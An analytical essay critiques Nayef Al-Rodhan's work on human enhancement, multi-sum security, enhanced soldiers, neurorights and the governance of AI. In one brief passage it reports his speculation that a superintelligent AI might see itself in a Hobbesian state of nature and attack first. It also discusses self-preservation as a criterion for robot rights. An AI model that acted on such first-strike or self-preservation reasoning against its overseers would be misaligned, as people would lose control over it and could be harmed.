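Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, people have rights simply because they are human. In *Brain Gain*, Al-Rodhan says this works because we share an understanding of what a human is and of the physical and psychological needs we have in common. He thinks that understanding might break down if some people were enhanced and others were not, which would make human rights an incomplete or even unhelpful guide to how states should behave.

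Al-Rodhan's argument seems too pessimistic for most enhancements. A woman with a perfect memory still needs food and feels pain, and a government can still jail her for her opinions, so she needs the same protections as anyone else. Human rights have also never depended on ability, since a newborn has the same right as a professor not to be tortured. His argument is stronger for posthumans, because a being that felt no pain and did not age might have little use for some of our rights and need others that nobody has thought of.

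In his 2023 article for Research Features, Al-Rodhan asks whether transhumanism will threaten "our collective sense of a common moral status". Allen Buchanan has argued that moral status has a threshold, which anyone meets who can reason about how to act and answer for it. Someone who reasons far better does not have a higher moral status. On this view, enhanced and unenhanced people would be moral equals however much their abilities differed.

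Al-Rodhan can accept this and still worry, because he is predicting how people will behave. In 2018 he agreed that human rights doctrine gives everyone equal worth, but pointed out that humanity has long tolerated discrimination anyway. He could add that some legal rights depend on ability. For example, courts can take control of an adult's money if they find the adult unable to manage it. If most people could read and understand a 300-page contract in a minute, legislators might raise the standard for managing one's own affairs. Unenhanced adults who no longer met it would lose some of their independence, though they would keep their moral status.

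### Rich countries, poor countries and the multi-sum security principle

Al-Rodhan expects states to use enhancement to compete. Richer countries could afford to make their workers more productive and their soldiers better, which would increase their lead, and their rivals would then race to develop enhancements too. Longer healthy lives would also give a country more experienced scientists and leaders. Al-Rodhan had already observed in the 2011 book that scientists often work on what people in developed countries will pay for, so poorer countries may have to wait for technologies that suit their needs.

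He analyses these dangers with his multi-sum security principle, which he proposed in 2007. Al-Rodhan holds that security is no longer a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. He divides security into five dimensions (human, environmental, national, transnational and transcultural) and argues that no state or culture can be secure without good governance that provides "security through justice for all individuals, states, and cultures". He defines the dimensions in *Unlocking Human Capacity for Equitable Peace in an Anarchic and Hierarchical World*, an essay for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, and returns to them in his January 2026 essay on convergence for the Blog of the APA.

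A drug that removed the need for sleep would threaten human security, which covers people's dignity, rights and well-being, if employers began to expect night work from everyone. Environmental security would suffer because people would be awake for 24 hours a day instead of 16, and would use more light, heating and fuel. The drug would help national security, at least at first, by giving a country an army that could fight around the clock. Transnational security concerns threats that cross borders, and the drug might create a smuggling trade or help terrorists. Transcultural security is about peaceful coexistence between cultures. A community that kept a day of rest for religious reasons might refuse the drug, and its neighbours might come to think of its members as lazy.

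The five headings are a useful checklist, since a defence ministry on its own would probably consider only the army. They are less useful for making a decision, because Al-Rodhan gives no rule for weighing a gain in national security against a loss in human security. He believes no such gain can last. In *Brain Gain* he suggests this is because people at the bottom of a very unequal world become alienated and "ripe for radicalization", which endangers the rich countries too. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it would happen often enough to cancel a military advantage.

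### Enhanced soldiers

Armies already use enhancement. In *Transhumanism and War*, Al-Rodhan notes that American troops had wide access to amphetamines from the 1960s and first used modafinil in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the British defence ministry bought an estimated 24,000 modafinil tablets in 2004. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called the human being "the weakest link in Defense systems". Its projects included binoculars that detect threats by combining optics with the user's brain signals. A soldier can put these binoculars down. Al-Rodhan is more worried about changes inside the body, such as a chip beneath the skull that someone else could control remotely.

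He asks whether armies will coerce soldiers into enhancement in the name of "military necessity". Unlike a civilian who refuses a drug and can look for another job, a soldier who refuses an order may be punished. Even a voluntary drug is hard to turn down when the unit relies on everyone to stay awake. Coercion matters more if the enhancement is permanent. Modafinil wears off, but soldiers would keep an implant or altered gene when they return to civilian life, where a reduced sense of fear could be dangerous.

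Enhancing only some soldiers could damage the unit, because the others might resent them and the enhanced soldiers might expect special treatment. Armies have some experience with this, since special forces already get better training and equipment. A commander could avoid the problem by enhancing everyone, but then nobody could refuse. Al-Rodhan raises concerns about both unit cohesion and soldiers' freedom to refuse, but doesn't discuss how they conflict.

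He also asks who would be accountable if an enhanced soldier got out of control: the soldier, the engineer or the medical team. He leaves out the officer who ordered the enhancement, though that officer seems at least as accountable as the others.

Finally, he expects war to become more brutal if soldiers are stronger and feel less remorse. According to Justice Everywhere's *Just do(pe) it* (2025), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu similarly worried that a "morally corrupt" minority might misuse cognitive enhancement with catastrophic results, and proposed halting research on it unless moral enhancement advanced as well. But soldiers also commit atrocities out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and Al-Rodhan himself thinks brain stimulation might make them more disciplined. Whether enhancement made war more or less brutal would depend largely on what commanders wanted from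 it.

### The Air Force experiment

Al-Rodhan relies on research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory as evidence that brain stimulation works. In *Electric brain stimulation*, an enthusiastic announcement from an Ohio air base, Eaton (2014) wrote that airmen might soon carry a pocket-sized device that worked like a couple of cups of coffee, "only better".

In *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine*, McIntire and colleagues (2014) kept three groups of ten people awake for 30 hours. One group received a 2-milliamp current over the front of the brain for 30 minutes and chewed placebo gum. Another received sham stimulation and chewed caffeine gum. The third received sham stimulation and chewed placebo gum.

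The electrical stimulation prevented the usual decline in vigilance, and people who received it reported less fatigue and better mood than either of the other groups. According to a press report carried by the Oxford Martin School, they scored about 60% on a vigilance test at 8am, compared with 30% for the others. But stimulation and caffeine produced similar improvements on a short-term memory task and a reaction-time test.

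Al-Rodhan writes that the current kept soldiers "wide-awake, refreshed and alert for as long as 30 hours". He seems to have confused the length of the experiment with the length of the effect, which McIntire and colleagues put at several hours. He also says the research "proves" that armies will use military effectiveness to justify any scientific means, but an experiment on 30 tired people cannot prove that.

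The same team ran a larger experiment three years later, in which five groups of ten people stayed awake for 36 hours and received stimulation or caffeine at either 6pm or 4am. M3 India's *Transcranial direct current stimulation versus caffeine as a fatigue countermeasure* (2017) reports that stimulation was comparable to caffeine or possibly better, because its effects lasted longer and mood stayed more positive. This result supports the first but is more modest.

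Other evidence is mixed. *Impact of neuromodulation on excessive daytime sleepiness*, a review, describes an experiment with 23 sleep-deprived people in which stimulation reduced physical signs of sleepiness, but the improvement in how sleepy they felt was not statistically significant. In a pilot study with 15 people, stimulation made participants feel less drowsy. But another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, lists many studies in which this kind of stimulation had no effect on vigilance and several that found a benefit. Some evidence suggests it can also make sleep-deprived people perform worse. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, call for more research into whether improving one ability has harmful effects elsewhere, for example on how people take risks.

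Caffeine is still a sensible choice for a tired soldier. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies in military personnel, supports moderate doses as a short-term aid, though they cannot fully make up for lost sleep. Al-Rodhan's ethical questions about soldiers are still worth asking, but brain stimulation has not made them as urgent as he suggested in 2015.

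### Why rival states find it hard to agree

In 2015 Al-Rodhan called for global discussions and standards for military enhancement. Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, explains why these would be hard to achieve. States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, a condition international relations scholars call "anarchy". A state that gives up an advantage cannot be sure that its rival will do the same, so both may keep it even if both would prefer that neither had it.

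Haiden illustrates this with two hostile countries, each considering a technology that makes soldiers tougher and switches off their empathy. A group of ethicists in one country plans to sabotage the programme, and a similar group in the other promises to do the same. Even if both groups are sincere, one may fail, and the group that succeeds will then have exposed its own country to the other's enhanced army.

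Haiden doubts that a treaty would solve the problem. Countries that lag behind in research would gladly sign, but the leaders would have little reason to. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, won almost universal support, but substitutes for those chemicals already existed. He also does not expect enhancement to produce the kind of deterrence that has so far prevented nuclear war. Using a nuclear weapon invites retaliation, but a state that makes its workers more intelligent has not attacked anyone. Democracies rarely fight one another, but they do compete economically, as the United States and Japan did while they were allies. Haiden concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement effectively, much as Bertrand Russell argued in 1958 that only a world government could prevent nuclear war.

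This conclusion is too strong. Haiden himself says that the problem arises only when an enhancement is valuable enough to affect a state's power or wealth, and none of the drugs or stimulators described so far clearly is. Even rivals such as the United States and China ban gene-edited babies, although this may be a fairly easy case because a baby takes about eighteen years to become a soldier. A world state could also become a dictatorship, as Haiden acknowledges, and its citizens would then have no other country to flee to.

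His argument is still a serious difficulty for Al-Rodhan, who offers the multi-sum principle as an alternative to this kind of rivalry. In *Geopolitics of Dignity*, Al-Rodhan says that states should promote justice out of self-interest, because doing so is the only sustainable way to be secure. A president might believe this and still order the sleepless-soldier drug, because she could not be sure that the rival president believed it too. Al-Rodhan also expects public pressure for an ethical review to have more effect in the United States than in some other countries, so the states with the most open politics might be the first to restrain themselves.

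A state could adopt some rules without having to trust a rival. It could ban permanent implants for its own soldiers, require their consent and pay for their care after they leave the army. It would lose little fighting power as long as stimulants that wear off work about as well as implants.

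## Convergence with AI and the governance he proposes

Enhanced soldiers and workers are still people, so states can base rules for them on existing laws. Al-Rodhan increasingly expects humans to share the future with intelligent machines, and he now offers one set of principles for governing enhanced humans and machines.

### From smarter computers to Homo HURAQUS

In the 2011 book, Al-Rodhan treats AI as one technology among several. He notes that it already plays a role in every bank transfer, and he includes computers "with smarter-than-human intelligence" among the concepts scientists were working on. He lists mind uploading among the "more fantastical things".

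By 2020 Al-Rodhan was writing about machines that might act for themselves. In *A Neurophilosophy of Two Technological Game-Changers* (2020), he discusses superintelligence, which exceeds the greatest cognitive abilities of any human, and synthetic biology, which designs living systems that do not exist in nature. He thinks the two might converge. Engineers could build a superintelligent computer, but biologists might also redesign the human brain until it became superintelligent. Earlier the same month, he had discussed AI together with brain implants in *A Neurophilosophy of Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Computer Interface*.

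Al-Rodhan doubts that anyone could predict how a superintelligent being would behave. Even if its makers programmed it to be calm and cooperative, it would know more and think faster than they do. It might decide that it was living in what Thomas Hobbes called a state of nature, where no common authority protects anyone, and attack first. Al-Rodhan concludes that people know too little about the risks and should restrain the creation of such beings. That is a good reason for caution, but he does not say how much understanding would be enough to go ahead.

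In his January 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, Al-Rodhan introduces "Homo HURAQUS 2050", a "hybrid or enhanced entity" that he imagines appearing around 2050. HURAQUS stands for humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, quantum intelligence and synthetic biology. He says it could compete or collaborate with *Homo sapiens*, but also calls it a likely rival.

He connects it with "civilizational frontier risks", which he defines as systemic, cross-border and potentially existential challenges that arise when powerful technologies meet the human drives behind their use. They appear when technology advances faster than the ethics, politics and institutions needed to manage it. For example, AI tools that speed up vaccine research could also help someone engineer a pathogen that resists treatment and spreads across borders. A faulty implant that injures its owner would not qualify, even if the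 manufacturer was at fault.

The essay describes AI as approaching levels of reasoning and autonomy that challenge human oversight. This fairly describes the strongest systems in late 2026, although they are software, not hybrids.

### Enhanced humans and independent machines

Al-Rodhan used to discuss enhanced humans and independent machines separately. *Transdisciplinarity, neuro-techno-philosophy, and the future of philosophy* (2022) has one section on enhancement, which might turn philosophers into "transphilosophers", and another on "runaway technologies" that might overtake human intelligence. Homo HURAQUS combines the two. The 2026 essay associates the name with "hybrid human-machine evolution" in one passage and refers to "Homo HURAQUS and other advanced AI systems" in another.

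The difference matters for regulation. A law might sensibly require every humanoid robot to have an off switch that the police can use, but applying it to a woman with a memory implant would give the police power over her mind. She is still a citizen after the operation, so the main questions about her concern consent and fairness to others. The robot starts out as somebody's property, its maker can copy its software repeatedly, and people disagree about whether anyone can wrong it, so the first questions are who controls it and who pays for the damage it does.

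Al-Rodhan could reply that the hardest cases lie between enhanced people and machines. Suppose the woman's implant contains an AI that can make payments, and it sends her savings to a fraudster. Her bank might blame her, and she might blame the manufacturer. If the manufacturer then recalled the device, she could say that it had become part of her. The 2022 paper gives other borderline cases, such as computer chips that copy the structure of neurons, and organoids, tiny brain-like organs grown from stem cells. These cases need attention, but lawyers would find them easier if they first settled what is owed to enhanced people and what, if anything, is owed to machines.

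The 2050 date is another weakness, because Al-Rodhan gives neither a probability nor a series of steps leading to it. All four technologies in the acronym would have to be ready by then. If each had an even chance, and the four were independent, the chance of having them all would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Convergence would raise that chance, because progress in one field helps the others, but having all four could never be more likely than having the least likely one.

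It is also unclear why Al-Rodhan chose 2050. In 2022 he wrote that "in a hundred years" the study of human nature would concern substantially different entities. Just over three years later he brought the date forward by about seven decades without explaining why. He calls Homo HURAQUS a "potential strategic horizon", and planners often use scenarios without assigning them probabilities. But a government would want to know whether to expect the superintelligent machine or the enhanced human first, since it would prepare differently for each.

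### Rights for artificial agents

In 2018, after Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, Al-Rodhan argued in BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligent Agents* that nobody could yet make a strong case for robot rights. To deserve them, he wrote, an artificial agent would need to feel and display emotions, make moral choices and answer for them, and have self-awareness and "personal egoism". In 2022 he wrote that people should treat machines as agents if they prove to be emotional, amoral and egoist. In 2026 he added reasoning, memory of one's own past, self-preservation, goal-directed behaviour and moral awareness to his list.

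Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have intentions, so Al-Rodhan proposes asking whether it appears to have the qualities that characterize humans. His list of these qualities includes emotionality and egoism because they are part of his theory of human nature. Someone who thought people were born with a moral sense would write a different list.

A better reason to include them is that a being that suffers, or wants to go on living, has something to lose if it is switched off, unlike Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But then the ability to suffer should be enough for some protection. Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, even though the dog cannot make moral choices. The ability to make moral choices matters for whether we can hold someone responsible. By requiring both abilities, Al-Rodhan would deny any rights to a robot that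 could suffer but not make moral choices.

The egoism test would also let manufacturers avoid their obligations. A company could design robots that felt pain but gladly sacrificed themselves for their owners. These robots might fail the test, though they would seem to need protection more than selfish ones. Al-Rodhan recognizes that such lists have a general problem, since humans vary widely in their abilities and all have rights anyway.

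Emotion seems unnecessary for legal responsibility. A corporation has no emotions, but its victims can sue it because it has money to pay them. Al-Rodhan mentions corporations but thinks robots are different, since they have intelligence and social skills.

Al-Rodhan also uses egoism in another argument, taken from Hobbes, that rights help keep the peace between beings that can harm one another. A robot that had learned to protect itself might do so at people's expense, and a system of rights and duties would give it a reason not to. In 2020 Al-Rodhan himself raised a serious difficulty for this idea when he asked what the social contract could offer someone vastly superior to everyone else. The difficulty applies to robots because one that could easily defeat us would not need our protection.

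The question could become urgent before any machine can feel. KFCRIS's lecture summary *Sentient AI and Transdisciplinary Philosophy* warns that merely perceiving machines as conscious could disrupt society. For example, someone who believed that a care robot loved their mother might oppose replacing it, even if it felt nothing.

### The nine dignity needs

The 2011 book has an eleven-page chapter on criteria for regulating enhancement. Al-Rodhan considers which bodies should act, under headings for the United Nations, the "major technological players" and the relevant agencies. He then asks what should be permissible and who should decide. He gives the last question about two pages, though it may be the hardest. Patients can avoid national rules by travelling to a country with looser ones, while the UN would need a way to make governments obey its decisions. *Geostrategy and Governance of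 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Sustainable History summary on his website, says the book calls for "strict moral and legal guidelines" that balance innovation with dignity for all.

Dignity has since become his main standard. In his 2018 essay on sustainable history, Al-Rodhan argues that only "dignity-based governance" can last. He defines dignity as a set of nine needs, which go beyond freedom from humiliation: reason, security, human rights, accountability, transparency, justice, opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness. He thinks political theorists underrate dignity, which he considers even more central to human nature than the wish for liberty. This would explain why people in free countries can still feel excluded and hopeless.

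Suppose a company wants to sell a safe implant that gives healthy people a near-perfect memory, at a price of $200,000. A regulator can pursue several of the needs together. It can promote transparency by making the company publish its trial results, accountability by making it pay for injuries, and security by making it protect the device from hackers. These conditions might raise the price a little, but they do not conflict with one another.

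Opportunity and innovation are reasons to allow the sales. Buyers could retrain for a new profession much faster, and their money would pay for research into a cheaper model. Justice and inclusiveness are reasons against allowing them, because for some years only the rich would sit exams with a perfect memory. Human rights could support either side, since adults have a strong claim to decide what happens to their own bodies and other applicants have a claim to fair treatment. Reason does not settle the matter either, because a better memory gives people more facts but does not make them reason well.

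If early sales would bring the price down to $10,000 within ten years, the government could allow them and accept a decade of inequality. It could ban them, but then the cheaper version might never arrive. Or it could buy the implant for everyone, which would cost $2 trillion at the original price in a country with ten million adults. In 2020 Al-Rodhan wrote that "each and every one of these needs must be preserved", but none of these policies does that at an acceptable cost. He does not rank the needs or say how much of one a government may give up for another. His warning that nobody can be left behind suggests that he would put justice first, but if justice always took priority, it would be hard to see why he listed innovation as a need.

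Other writers give regulators more guidance. In *Regulating Human Enhancement*, Brownsword proposes two tests for a community that takes rights seriously. Regulators should ask whether using the new ability would infringe other people's rights, as X-ray vision might infringe privacy, and whether it would threaten the basic conditions that a moral community needs. They should permit an enhancement only if it passes both tests. An implant that recorded every conversation might fail the first test, while one that only improved natural recall would probably pass it. The second test is vaguer, and people could argue at length over whether a memory gap between rich and poor would threaten those basic conditions.

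Utilitarians measure only welfare, so they could at least try to weigh ten years of inequality against a cheaper implant later. Brownsword cites the philosopher John Harris, who takes this approach and thinks people sometimes have a positive moral duty to enhance themselves. Al-Rodhan would probably object that a policy can raise total welfare while humiliating a minority. His list of nine needs has that advantage over a single measure, but the needs are unranked, so a regulator can use them to defend almost any decision about the implant.

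### Chile and UNESCO

In *The Rise of Neurotechnology Calls for a Parallel Focus on Neurorights* (Scientific American, May 2021), Al-Rodhan welcomed a Chilean bill on "neurorights", special protections for the brain and data about it. The bill covered personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equitable access to technologies that augment people, and protection against bias and discrimination. He worried that companies such as Neuralink would collect brain data much as technology companies already collect other personal data. He complained that technology frameworks had mostly been "ineffectual when put into practice" and urged the United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD to watch Chile closely.

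In October 2021 Chile became the first country to put neurorights in its constitution, according to Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024) in *Neurorights in the Constitution*. The amendment requires special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied these protections to Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for reading brain activity. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the court found Emotiv had violated a user's rights to mental integrity and privacy by storing his brain data, and ordered the company to delete it.

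The user was Guido Girardi, a former senator. According to a timeline by the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, he had earlier met the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste to explore the amendment. Girardi therefore knew the law unusually well, and an ordinary customer might never have sued. But the court ruled unanimously and gave him an effective remedy.

The ruling also left gaps. In 2024 Chile's health authority concluded that the headset fell outside the ordinary rules for medical devices. The journalist Spichak reports that some experts think neurorights undermine existing rights. They may worry that if brain data needs a special right, a company could argue that the ordinary right to privacy never covered it.

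For Al-Rodhan, the more serious gap concerns enhancement. The Neurorights Foundation says the law that Chilean legislators approved in September 2021 establishes rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy. Its description does not mention equitable access, the part of the bill that would help someone who could not afford the memory implant. The omission is understandable, since a court can order a company to delete a file much more easily than it can order a government to provide $2 trillion for access.

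UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. Fundación Bankinter's *Securing neurorights to advance neurotechnology* describes UNESCO's approach as based on human rights, which is close to Al-Rodhan's. The recommendation reaches far more countries than Chile's constitution, but unlike a treaty it is not binding, so Girardi could not have used it alone to make Emotiv delete anything. It can still matter if governments copy it into their own laws.

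### Whether shared risk can replace enforcement

In the January 2026 essay, Al-Rodhan gives three "strategic imperatives" for governing the new technologies. One is dignity-based governance. Another is transdisciplinary philosophy, in which philosophers, neuroscientists, engineers and policymakers work together to anticipate long-term consequences. The third is Symbiotic Realism, his theory that states are so interdependent that they must cooperate to protect their own interests.

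Transdisciplinary philosophy would probably improve advice. An engineer could say whether a memory implant was likely to record other people's conversations, and philosophers could explain why that mattered. But expert committees can disagree, and someone then has to choose between their recommendations. In 2020 Al-Rodhan also proposed better education and more social solidarity, because the people who design a superintelligent system will pass on some of their values to it. This is sensible, but children starting school today will not be designing AI systems for many years.

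One objection to these proposals is that Al-Rodhan offers principles without thresholds or a way to enforce them. In his 2023 article for Research Features, he wants "all stakeholders" to make enhancement "safe, fair, and transparent", but he doesn't say how safe it must be or who would punish a company that refuses. His advice on AI has the same problem. In *Sentience, Safe AI and The Future of Philosophy*, he writes that governments should regulate AI "just like any other technology". But a drug company must prove that its product works before selling it and an office software company need not, so what this regulation would require depends on which technology he has in mind. The comparison is also odd given his view that AI may one day deserve rights.

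His best reply is that states have their own reasons to cooperate. He argues that no country can deal alone with AI-engineered pathogens, quantum-enabled cyberattacks or military systems that escalate a crisis faster than humans can react. Under Symbiotic Realism, states should therefore aim for absolute gains. A government interested in absolute gains would sign an agreement that made its country 3% richer even if it made a rival 6% richer. A government that expects the rival to spend the extra money on weapons may refuse. In an interview with Research Outreach, Al-Rodhan calls his alternative "symbiotic non-conflictual competition".

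Distrust makes this difficult. According to GZERO Media's *Security in a fragmented world* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer sees "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. But states that distrust each other can still cooperate when both fear the same accident. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. The United States and China could likewise want a warning before a malfunctioning AI system started a war.

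Enhancement is a harder case for Al-Rodhan's reply. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill people in the country that made it, so that country's government has a selfish reason to be careful. A memory implant that works well mainly benefits the country whose workers have it, and that country may even want its rivals to fall behind. Shared risk would give states a reason to agree on laboratory safety or limits on autonomous weapons, but much less reason to agree on who may buy an implant.

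States can sometimes regulate foreign companies without such an agreement. Without waiting for a treaty with the United States, Chile's court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete Girardi's data. A country could likewise use its courts to set conditions for foreign companies selling implants there, though it could not stop its citizens from travelling abroad to buy them.
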